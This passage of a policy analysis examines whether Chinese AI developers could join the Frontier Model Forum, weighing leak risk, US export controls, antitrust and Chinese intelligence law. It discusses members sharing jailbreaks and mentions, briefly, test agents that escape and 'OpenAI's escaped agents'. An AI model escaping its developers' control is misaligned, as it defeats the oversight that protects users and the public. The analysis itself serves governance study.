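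The Forum, however, collects weaknesses and test results from six competitors and puts them into a form that others can use, so a member would have far less searching to do than a spy. Google detected Ding's copying, but there would be no theft to detect when a member read messages it was entitled to receive. A thief could already steal the same collection by breaking into any one of the present members, and a seventh member of any nationality would somewhat increase that risk. The espionage objection is therefore weak for training secrets, which the Forum does not share, but it is serious for live indicators and for the abilities of models that nobody outside the company has seen.

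### Whether the others would keep talking

The Forum's view of information sharing supports the case against admission. In its May brief, the Forum says that sharing depends heavily on trust, and warns that its value "erodes quickly" if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It also argues that companies will rationally limit what they share if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. A Chinese member with a duty to report to its own government would create a similar problem for the other members. These are the Forum's expectations, and it has published no measurements of how its members behave.

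The closest precedent is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare protections for their customers. It has had Chinese members for well over a decade. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that one of them, Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft expelled the company and tightened its controls, but other Chinese companies continued to take part.

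A more serious case followed in July 2025, when hackers attacked organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that MAPP members had received notices about the problem on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft found that the attacks began as early as 7 July, the day before it released its repair, so the first attackers could not have worked out the flaws by studying the repair, as attackers often do. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme at the security company Trend Micro that buys reports of software flaws, thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the attack.

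That suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The hackers could have found the flaws themselves or stolen the details from Microsoft. SC Media UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* notes that Microsoft gave no further details of its investigation and did not name the companies it restricted.

Microsoft acted without public proof of a leak. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that it limited access to early warnings for members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", including China. Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) reports that these members now receive a general written description of a flaw instead of *proof-of-concept code*, which demonstrates how to exploit it. Microsoft applied the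 rule by country, so it covers companies that nobody suspects of a leak.

Views differ on whether Microsoft should have trusted such members. In The Wire China's *Microsoft’s Hacking Headache* (2025), Mei Danowski, who writes about China's cybersecurity industry, said it was reasonable to choose the established companies VenusTech and NSFOCUS if they were not on a sanctions list. Other experts told the magazine that Chinese security companies differ in their willingness to take part in offensive hacking. Both views imply that Microsoft should have judged companies one by one, which is hard to do from abroad.

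Information in MAPP flows mainly from Microsoft to the members, so the program can't show whether competitors in the Forum would stop confiding in each other if a Chinese company joined. It does show that Microsoft, which now belongs to the Forum, responded to a suspected leak by continuing to send warnings but removing the most useful and most dangerous part.

A simple calculation suggests that admitting a newcomer more likely to leak would deter the Forum's members from sharing some of their more sensitive warnings. A member that shares a warning today sends it to five others. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Adding a newcomer with a 10% chance raises this to 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.9, or 14.4%. Suppose sharing is worth 1 point to the sender, because the others help fix the problem and will share their own warnings in return. The sender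 breaks even when the harm from a leak, multiplied by the chance of one, equals 1. Before the newcomer joins, it will share any warning whose leak would do it less than about 20 points of harm. Afterwards, that limit falls to about 7 points.

The percentages are guesses, and the calculation ignores any help the newcomer gives. But it shows which information members would stop sharing. They would go on reporting near misses, which do little harm if they leak, and they already keep the most dangerous findings to themselves. They would stop sharing information that falls in between, such as working jailbreaks and detailed tests, so the five companies that now receive it would lose it and the newcomer wouldn't get it either. If the newcomer's chance of leaking were 1% like everyone else's, the limit would only fall from about 20 points to 17, so nearly all of the loss comes from the others' distrust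 of the newcomer. A Chinese company with a clean record could still face that distrust, because Microsoft's rule depends on where a member is based and what the law there requires of it.

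## What export control, competition and Chinese law allow

Microsoft could set its own terms for the Chinese members of MAPP, but a safety body based in the United States would have less freedom. American export law limits what its members may tell a Chinese company, and Chinese law limits what the company may say in return. No law on either side appears to bar a Chinese developer from joining the Frontier Model Forum. The limits on what members can exchange are much tighter for Z.ai than for its Chinese competitors.

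### Who is on the lists

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

On 16 January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and nine related companies to its Entity List. BIS said in its notice (Federal Register, 2025) that it did so because they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Anyone sending them an item covered by the export rules needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse. Zhipu called the decision baseless and, in a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs (2025), promised to go on taking part in global AI "adhering to the highest safety standards".

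Zhipu was still on the US government's screening list in late April 2026, according to Base's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, a compilation of official records. The compilation shows no match for Zhipu on the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons. Americans may have almost no dealings with anyone on the Treasury's list and could not accept a membership fee from them. The Entity List restricts only what goes to the company, so the Forum could read Zhipu's application, accept its fee and listen to its reports. Legal problems would start when an American member replied. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) still expected the listing to damage the company's cooperation abroad.

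DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax appear not to be on the Entity List, though Bessent still described designation as an option in July. The September advisory on distillation imposed no licence requirement. Alibaba and ByteDance also appear not to be on the list. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, but being on it mainly bars a company from defence contracts and does not stop Americans from talking to it.

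A company's export control status can change overnight. BIS published the rule against Zhipu without inviting comment first, and it took effect the same day. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on its restricted-party lists, then suspended the measure under the trade truce with China, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. A body with a Chinese member would have to check the lists before each exchange as well as before admission.

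### When a conversation counts as an export

Export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. The statute defines *technology* as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology, whether or not anyone has written it down (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as exporting it, even inside the United States, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. For example, if a Google engineer explains controlled technology to a Chinese employee of Moonshot at a workshop in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to China. The same rule applies to foreign staff at American companies, so the Forum's present members already have to be careful what they tell some of their own employees.

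Much of what people say about safety isn't technology in this sense. Nobody could build anything from a remark that test agents tend to escape, but someone might from a detailed account of the training set-up that produced the escape.

Export control rules do not cover information that a company publishes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) counts information as published when the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Information available only to paying members can still qualify if any interested person could pay the fee and join. Information exchanged in the Forum would not qualify, because the Forum admits only companies that meet its criteria and keeps what they share confidential. Members who want Z.ai to know something can avoid the problem by publishing it.

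Whether an American company needs a licence to share unpublished technology depends on how sensitive the technology is and who receives it. The Commerce Control List names the items that need particular care. Almost everything else under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) falls into a catch-all category called EAR99. An American company can usually send EAR99 technology to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence, but not to a company on the Entity List. It could therefore share an unpublished slide about a faulty test environment with Moonshot, but not with Z.ai, which is on the list.

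Some safety information comes close to what the Control List covers. Rules that BIS issued in 2021 control technology for developing intrusion software, but they exempt *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. If Anthropic sent Moonshot a jailbreak so that Moonshot could repair Kimi, the report would fit the purpose of that exemption, though BIS wrote it with software flaws in mind. The exemption would not be enough for a report to Z.ai, because sending Z.ai anything the export rules cover requires a licence, whether or not it is on the Control List. An American company would also need a licence to show any Chinese developer material for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, if that material contains controlled know-how about producing a dangerous pathogen.

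### The exception that began with Huawei

The Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei took part in the bodies that write 5G standards, so American engineers could break the law by speaking freely in meetings it attended. Six days after the listing, BIS issued a temporary licence that let them continue. In June 2020 a permanent rule allowed American companies to release certain low-level technology to Huawei inside recognised standards organisations.

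That rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later acknowledged that American companies had also stopped sharing information in standards bodies when other listed companies were present, and that some of these bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. Its *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) therefore tied the permission to the activity instead of the organisation and extended it to other listed companies, but only those whose entries relied on one particular section of the regulations. More than 400 companies had been added to the list under other sections since the 2020 rule.

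The version in force since July 2024 removes *standards-related activity* from the export rules altogether, whoever is listening. It sets these conditions:

- The exchange must serve to develop, adopt or apply a standard, meaning a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Checking whether a product meets the standard also counts.
- The technology must be EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or of certain specified kinds that concern cryptography.
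- The standard must already be public, or the people working on it must intend to publish it.

The definition doesn't depend on who may attend, so a closed industry forum could use the exception for some of its work. If the six American members and Z.ai drafted a common method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and meant to publish it, their ordinary technical discussions while drafting would probably be free of export control. If Anthropic then told the same group about an unrepaired jailbreak, it would need a licence, because the group includes Z.ai and the warning would not be part of a published standard. SAFA's planned standards on testing and incident reports would also fit the exception if the founders published them.

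Standards organisations asked BIS for a broader exception. One said it was losing time-sensitive information about cyber incidents, threats and vulnerabilities, and others wanted the exception to cover members' exchanges about emerging issues. BIS accepted many of the comments but kept the exception tied to standards. American law therefore separates the Forum's best practices from its confidential exchange, roughly where Bucknall and colleagues separated protocols from more sensitive work.

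Supporters of admission can use some of the government's reasoning. BIS concluded that the danger of losing American influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed companies. It cited the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, where the American and Russian aviation authorities both help set safety standards. But BIS wanted to keep American companies in the lead, and its argument does not extend to sensitive information.

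### Lawyers who go further than the law

Professional bodies sometimes do less than the rules allow. Before the 2024 revision, one organisation warned BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

In 2026 a similar dispute arose at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. According to CoinGeek, the organisers cited American sanctions when they refused papers from certain Chinese scholars and barred them from reviewing. The China Association for Science and Technology and several scientific societies then boycotted the conference. Weeks later, 16 societies affiliated with the association founded a group on AI governance and said they opposed "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles".

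CoinGeek is mainly a blockchain news site, and its short account doesn't name the list the organisers applied. Whether they had to act depends on which list it was. Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans to provide services to the people they name, but the Entity List does not. Export rules also treat a manuscript as published once its author submits it for publication, so the manuscripts that reviewers read count as published. If the organisers turned scholars away only because their employers were on the Entity List, they went further than the law required.

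The Forum's lawyers would have stronger reasons for caution than a conference's lawyers, because Forum members exchange material that nobody intends to publish. They would probably advise excluding Z.ai from all exchanges rather than reviewing each message, which could leave Z.ai a member in name only.

### The controls of June and November 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company could not quickly separate users by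 nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later Anthropic posted that the Department had lifted the controls on both models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Lutnick confirmed this and wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

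The legal theory behind the controls may outlast them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export control to regulate a particular frontier model. According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, the Department also counted remote use of a model as an export, which contradicts the position BIS took in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

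The published passages of the letter concern access to the models and do not mention conversations about them. A Chinese developer would have needed a licence to test Fable in those weeks, but the ordinary rules on technology would have covered a discussion of its weaknesses. Approving such a discussion would still have been legally risky, because a jailbreak apparently prompted the order and Forum members report jailbreaks to one another. If the Department thinks that bypassing Fable's safeguards gives access to a cyberweapon, it may well object to anyone explaining the method to Moonshot. It would not need a new rule, because one of the powers Lutnick cited lets BIS inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an item if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

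A rule in force since 19 November requires suppliers of advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers have to look past intermediaries, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies. In a statement quoted in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, BIS said it wanted to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

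This rule does not cover talks, test results or membership of an industry body. It would matter if, for instance, a safety body ran a shared test centre in Singapore. A Chinese member could use a few dozen chips there, but giving it access to a cluster of 800 H100s would require a licence. Lawyers describe an exclusion for commercial recommender systems but none for safety testing.

BIS also used the rule to repeal a Biden-era control on model weights that the Trump administration had never enforced. The repeal makes little difference here, since nobody expects members of a safety body to share their weights.

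Official contacts continued alongside the controls. VOA (2026) reports that in November, when Washington and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, Bessent was planning talks with China on safety warnings and ways to test advanced systems. However, an understanding between governments would not authorize companies to hold similar talks. American members would need an exemption in the export rules, perhaps like the one Just Security recommended for safety dialogues.

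### What competitors may agree on

American competition law would apply to the Forum's members in much the same way if a Chinese company joined. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who fix prices or divide up customers break it automatically, but courts judge most other arrangements by their effects.

Competitors can exchange security warnings with relatively little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added legal protection for companies that exchange threat indicators, though Congress has renewed it only for short periods since its original term ended in September 2025. The Act may not cover a warning that a model helps with biological weapons,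 but such a warning hardly restrains trade. Companies should not need a waiver to tell one another about a jailbreak. Discussing prices, launch dates or planned purchases of computing power would be much riskier, and Meserole's request to Congress for clearer guidance suggests that members are unsure what they may share.

An agreement to slow down would be far more exposed to antitrust challenge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that privately agreed to delay their models could expect a similar ruling. They could probably defend a common safety test more easily, since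 each company could still release its model as soon as it passed. Amodei's essay allowed for the antitrust problem by asking for government help.

Competition law could even help a rejected applicant. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, whose by-laws let member newspapers keep their competitors out of its news service. In 1985 the Court held that a cooperative does not automatically break the law by excluding a competitor, and that much depends on whether outsiders need what the group controls. Moonshot built Kimi K3 without the Forum, so it would struggle to show such a need. It would have a better case against SAFA if customers began to require a certificate from SAFA's auditors. The members could justify the exclusion with evidence of distillation or advice on export control, but emails complaining about Moonshot's low prices would seriously weaken their defense.

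### What a Chinese member would owe Beijing

Microsoft restricted its Chinese MAPP members in response to regulations in force in China since September 2021. Makers of network products, including software, must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The regulations also forbid passing details of undisclosed flaws to organisations abroad, other than the product's maker.

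It is unclear whether a jailbreak of an AI model counts as such a flaw. If it does, a Chinese member would have problems both receiving and sharing reports. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak that also worked on Kimi, Moonshot would know of a flaw in its own product and have two days to tell the ministry, perhaps before Anthropic had repaired Claude. If Moonshot found a jailbreak of Claude, it could tell Anthropic but could not tell the other five members until the flaw became public.

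Critics more often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about that work. On a plain reading, an intelligence service could ask a Chinese member for the Forum's documents, and the member could not tell the other members about the request.

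Specialists disagree about how much Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law adds. Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, warned in 2017 that the law shifted citizens' duties from defending against foreign spies towards helping China's own. Lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Beijing firm, told American regulators in a 2018 declaration supporting Huawei that Chinese law did not empower the government to make the company plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording matters little when a company cannot resist the government in an independent court. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that commentators make too much of Article 7, since the authorities have other ways to compel help.

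If Clarke and Daum are right, a contract, a legal opinion or a change to Article 7 would not protect the Forum. American companies can also receive secret orders, for example under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but they can contest them in court, and some have. The Forum would be wise to assume that Beijing can get whatever a Chinese member holds if it wants it badly enough, though Beijing would not necessarily ask for every report of a near miss.

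The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security authorities collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Data that regulators class as "important" must pass a security assessment before leaving the country, and results showing that a Chinese model can attack power stations might well fall into that class. The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, also covers science and technology, so a developer probably could not tell Google what had gone wrong with a model it built for a ministry.

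China has its own export controls. Exporters need a licence to send certain technologies abroad, and in 2020 the government added some AI technologies to the list, including personalised recommendation. The controls apply to technical cooperation as well as sales. Chinese developers regularly publish model weights and technical papers, so officials evidently tolerate a great deal of sharing, but that tolerance could end if regulators adopt the limits on foreign access they were considering in July.

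China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions forbids organisations in China to help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies. If the Forum admitted Moonshot and Z.ai but withheld papers from Z.ai because of the Entity List, Moonshot might break this law by promising not to share those papers with Z.ai.

None of this would obviously stop a Chinese company from joining the Forum, publishing safety guidelines or helping draft standards. Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments without any visible trouble in China. The table shows how the American and Chinese rules would probably apply to Moonshot, which appears to be on no relevant list, and to Z.ai.

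| What the member might do | Moonshot | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Join, pay fees, attend meetings on published work | lawful now | lawful now |
| Help to draft a standard for publication, using low-level technology | lawful now | lawful now |
| Receive an unpublished technical account of an accident | lawful now in most cases | lawful with a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
| Receive an unrepaired jailbreak from an American member | unclear since the June letter, though probably lawful | lawful with a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
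| Receive biological test material that contains controlled know-how | lawful with a licence | lawful with a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
| Use more than about 760 H100 chips in a shared test centre abroad | lawful with a licence | lawful with a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
| Tell all members about an undisclosed jailbreak of Claude | unclear under Chinese law | unclear under Chinese law |
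| Agree privately with competitors to delay new models | unclear, with a high risk under competition law | unclear, with a high risk under competition law |
| Agree with competitors on prices or customers | unlawful | unlawful |

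## Whose authority would the body carry?

Even if lawyers on both sides found a way for Moonshot to join, people would still dispute the body's authority. One complaint is that a club of American companies has no business setting rules for the world. Another is that a body with members answerable to the Chinese Communist Party could not act independently and would lend those members respectability. Both concern legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected by a rule have good reason to accept it as more than one side's wishes.

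How much legitimacy a body needs depends on what it does. The Frontier Model Forum's practices are voluntary even for its members, so it needs little international legitimacy to advise a company such as Microsoft on biology testing. The body Hassabis proposed would need far more, because developers anywhere in the world would eventually have to pass its tests to offer a frontier model in the United States. SAFA would fall in between if large customers began to ask for certificates from its auditors.

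### Closed clubs

In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect AI technology and its supply chains. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* lists the partners as South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The next day a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether the pact could affect the summit. According to VOA, she said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groups.

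Mao was talking about a pact between governments to stop theft and smuggling and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. It does not cover model testing, and no company signed it. A source familiar with the pact told the Korean paper that its text does not single out China, although the paper also reports a widespread view that the pact builds a bloc without China. Beijing would probably describe the Forum or SAFA in similar terms, but Mao did not mention either.

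China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, had given a fuller version at a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. People Matters' *Tech leaders to UN* quotes his warning against "a petty us-vs-them clique in the tech sector". According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), he also argued that such circles endanger everyone by splitting technical standards and leaving systems incompatible.

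The concern about incompatible standards is reasonable, whoever raises it. If SAFA and a Chinese body defined a dangerous cyberattack ability differently, a company in Jakarta that used both Claude and Kimi would get safety verdicts it couldn't compare. But the two bodies could avoid this by agreeing on definitions, without sharing any members.

Countries with no stake in DeepSeek's success make a similar complaint. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that at the same session Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" they had little part in shaping. Admitting DeepSeek would not address her complaint, because it would only expand the membership from companies in one rich country to companies in the two countries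 that already lead in AI.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Criticism from within the United States also favours remedies other than Chinese membership. When AI executives joined the leaders of the G7 in Évian, France, in June 2026, Hassabis called for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with the "international democratic community". *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, advises governments to accept the idea on condition that governments and civil society help write the standards and that somebody can enforce them. It argues that companies usually write technical standards for how their products work together, and would be glad to stop there. It says companies shouldn't write standards for their own conduct alone, because those affect competitors, workers and the public.

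On this view, the Forum's weakness is that companies control it, and admitting another company, from Hangzhou or anywhere else, would not change that. Altman made a similar point at the Security Council, saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that he wanted governments accountable to their people to shape them. Three weeks earlier his company had begun to roll out its most capable model, and the following day The Information reported that the company was planning SAFA without government oversight.

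Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, as a precedent. It blacklists countries that don't comply, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them, so outsiders could hardly escape its rules. China joined in 2007, after others had written the original rules, and later held the presidency. So a body can gain acceptance after it starts work if it admits those it judges. But the task force consists of governments, which could enforce the rules at home. A group of companies lacks that power and would find it harder to persuade Beijing that its rules served more than its members' interests.

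### China's alternative

China supports a separate international body for governing AI. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai and will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. China's Foreign Ministry presents it as a response to the wishes of the Global South.

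A signature usually commits a government only to consider ratifying, so the organisation's standing is still uncertain. It will also have trouble claiming to speak for the world, since its 29 countries are about 15% of the UN's 193 members. The United States can gather as many countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in June on a pro-growth approach to AI. The paper describes China's organisation as part of an alternative institutional structure. That is hard to reconcile with Mao's objection to groupings, although the organisation may well be open to any country that wants to join.

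The UN has the best claim to universality. All 193 members could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. But the Trump administration rejects any global authority over AI, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that bodies like it should share best practices rather than regulate. Approval of a common test by a universal body may therefore take a long time. This is a fair reason to let companies begin without it, but it does not entitle them to decide for everyone else.

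### An empty chair in New York

The Security Council session was the closest Chinese developers have come to a place alongside the leading American ones. About two days before, two unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek would be among the companies briefing the Council. One said that Moonshot and other Chinese companies had also received invitations to make statements, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend, and the source warned that plans could change at the last minute.

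They probably did change. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that executives from three companies, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, briefed the Council. The other press accounts name the same three and quote no Chinese company. A junior representative of DeepSeek or Moonshot may have spoken without any reporter noticing, but no statement by either company has come to light.

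Before the session, the state-run Global Times had treated the invitation as a success. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that Chinese commentators saw it as recognition that governance needs every major technology power. One of them, Chen Jing, suggested that the UN could host shared infrastructure such as vulnerability reporting, with technical help from China and Western countries. His proposal would have states do what the Forum's members do privately, and he didn't ask for a seat in the Forum.

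According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents because comparable American models had more restrictions. The model's makers apparently did not come up in the session. If a body of American companies agreed on what models should refuse to do, its members might overlook defenders like Hugging Face. A Chinese member could raise the point, but Hugging Face could raise it just as well.

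### How party and state steer the companies

The argument that Chinese members would not be independent rests mostly on how the Chinese system works in general, because outsiders rarely see how officials deal with a particular laboratory. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more full Party members, including private companies, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions it needs for its activities. This organisation gives the Party a channel into the company that no shareholder controls, though in some private companies it may do little beyond study sessions.

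In a few cases the state also has a seat on a company's board. In 2021 a state-owned investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A government-backed fund later took a similar stake in an Alibaba media unit. Both cases involve news, video or entertainment businesses, so they are weaker evidence about a company like Moonshot, which mainly builds models.

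Licensing reaches more of the developers. Since August 2023 a company has had to register its algorithm and pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had tested the political answers of models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and others with batches of questions. The effect is visible in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American reference models did.

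Companies also know that the state can punish them for defiance. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later they stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing ever, that of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. An executive who remembers that has reason to avoid embarrassing the Party even without an order.

Chinese developers still have some independence from the state. They compete fiercely with one another, and even the American agencies that accused six of them of systematic distillation thought Beijing had encouraged the practice without directing it. A Chinese representative would probably speak freely about agents that escape from tests or ways to measure how much models help with biological weapons, but would probably follow the official line if the body wanted to blame a hacking campaign on Chinese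 intelligence or endorse a slowdown that Beijing opposed.

### Joining without permission

No general Chinese law appears to require a private company to get approval before joining a foreign industry body. The Chinese search company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 and left in 2020. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon had founded the Partnership, an American-based non-profit, in 2016 to study good practice in AI. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed the Seoul Commitments.

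The Forum is more delicate, because it deals with cyberattacks and weapons and its members talk to the American government. A Chinese developer would be foolish to apply without sounding out Chinese officials first. Those officials could also stop it from taking part without forbidding it to join. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, where most Forum meetings presumably take place. The boycott of NeurIPS by Chinese scientific societies also suggests that a company could come under pressure to leave whenever a dispute arose between the governments. In effect, the company's membership would depend on Beijing's consent.

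### What Washington asks of its companies

A Chinese applicant could say much the same about the companies already inside. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for deciding which frontier models the government should cover. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. It explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. That same month, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide.

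The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also tightened these ties, though less formally. Trump signed it on 29 September with Nvidia, xAI and four of the Forum's six members (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. The companies can thus keep government officials off SAFA's board and still have promised the president much the same things, and Beijing may see little difference.

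Washington's view of China would also influence the companies. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration's AI plan calls for countering China's influence in international AI bodies. That policy concerns intergovernmental bodies and does not restrict the Forum, but companies that had just promised the president to behave responsibly would hesitate to invite DeepSeek onto their board.

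Still, American companies can refuse their government openly and challenge a punishment in court. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled for it at a preliminary stage. No Chinese AI developer is known to have fought its government like this in public. This difference is the best reason to expect more independence from American companies, and it would matter most in a dispute over something the state badly wanted.

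### One vote, or a veto

The Forum's voting rule would partly determine how much independence it risked by admitting a dependent member. If the board decided by simple majority, one Chinese member among seven would lose whenever the other six agreed. If it worked by consensus, that member could block anything, including a warning about Chinese hackers. If three Chinese companies joined and the rules required two thirds, a proposal would need six of nine votes, so the three could together block any measure that even one American company declined to support.

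A subtler problem is deciding what counts as safety. The Forum counts jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities that members should report, and these would include a prompt that gets Moonshot's model Kimi past its safeguards to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. If members reported that prompt and Moonshot fixed the vulnerability, they would have helped improve Chinese censorship in the name of AI safety. They could prevent this by limiting reports to the severe harms the Forum exists to address, such as weapons and cyberattacks. This rule would be easy to write, and it would answer much of the worry about lending respectability, at least inside the body. It wouldn't affect the respectability DeepSeek could gain among customers who saw its name on the membership list, because they wouldn't read the rule.

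### Whether the companies want to come

No Chinese developer appears to have applied to the Forum or publicly asked to join. Chinese developers' public statements suggest little interest in its central concern. Reuters noted in September that the heads of China's leading developers had rarely spoken of AI systems deceiving humans or escaping control, and had stayed mostly silent while the Americans argued about these risks. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, relaying Nikkei Asia's reporting, describes Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, releasing 16 models in a month as Amodei was urging the industry to slow down.

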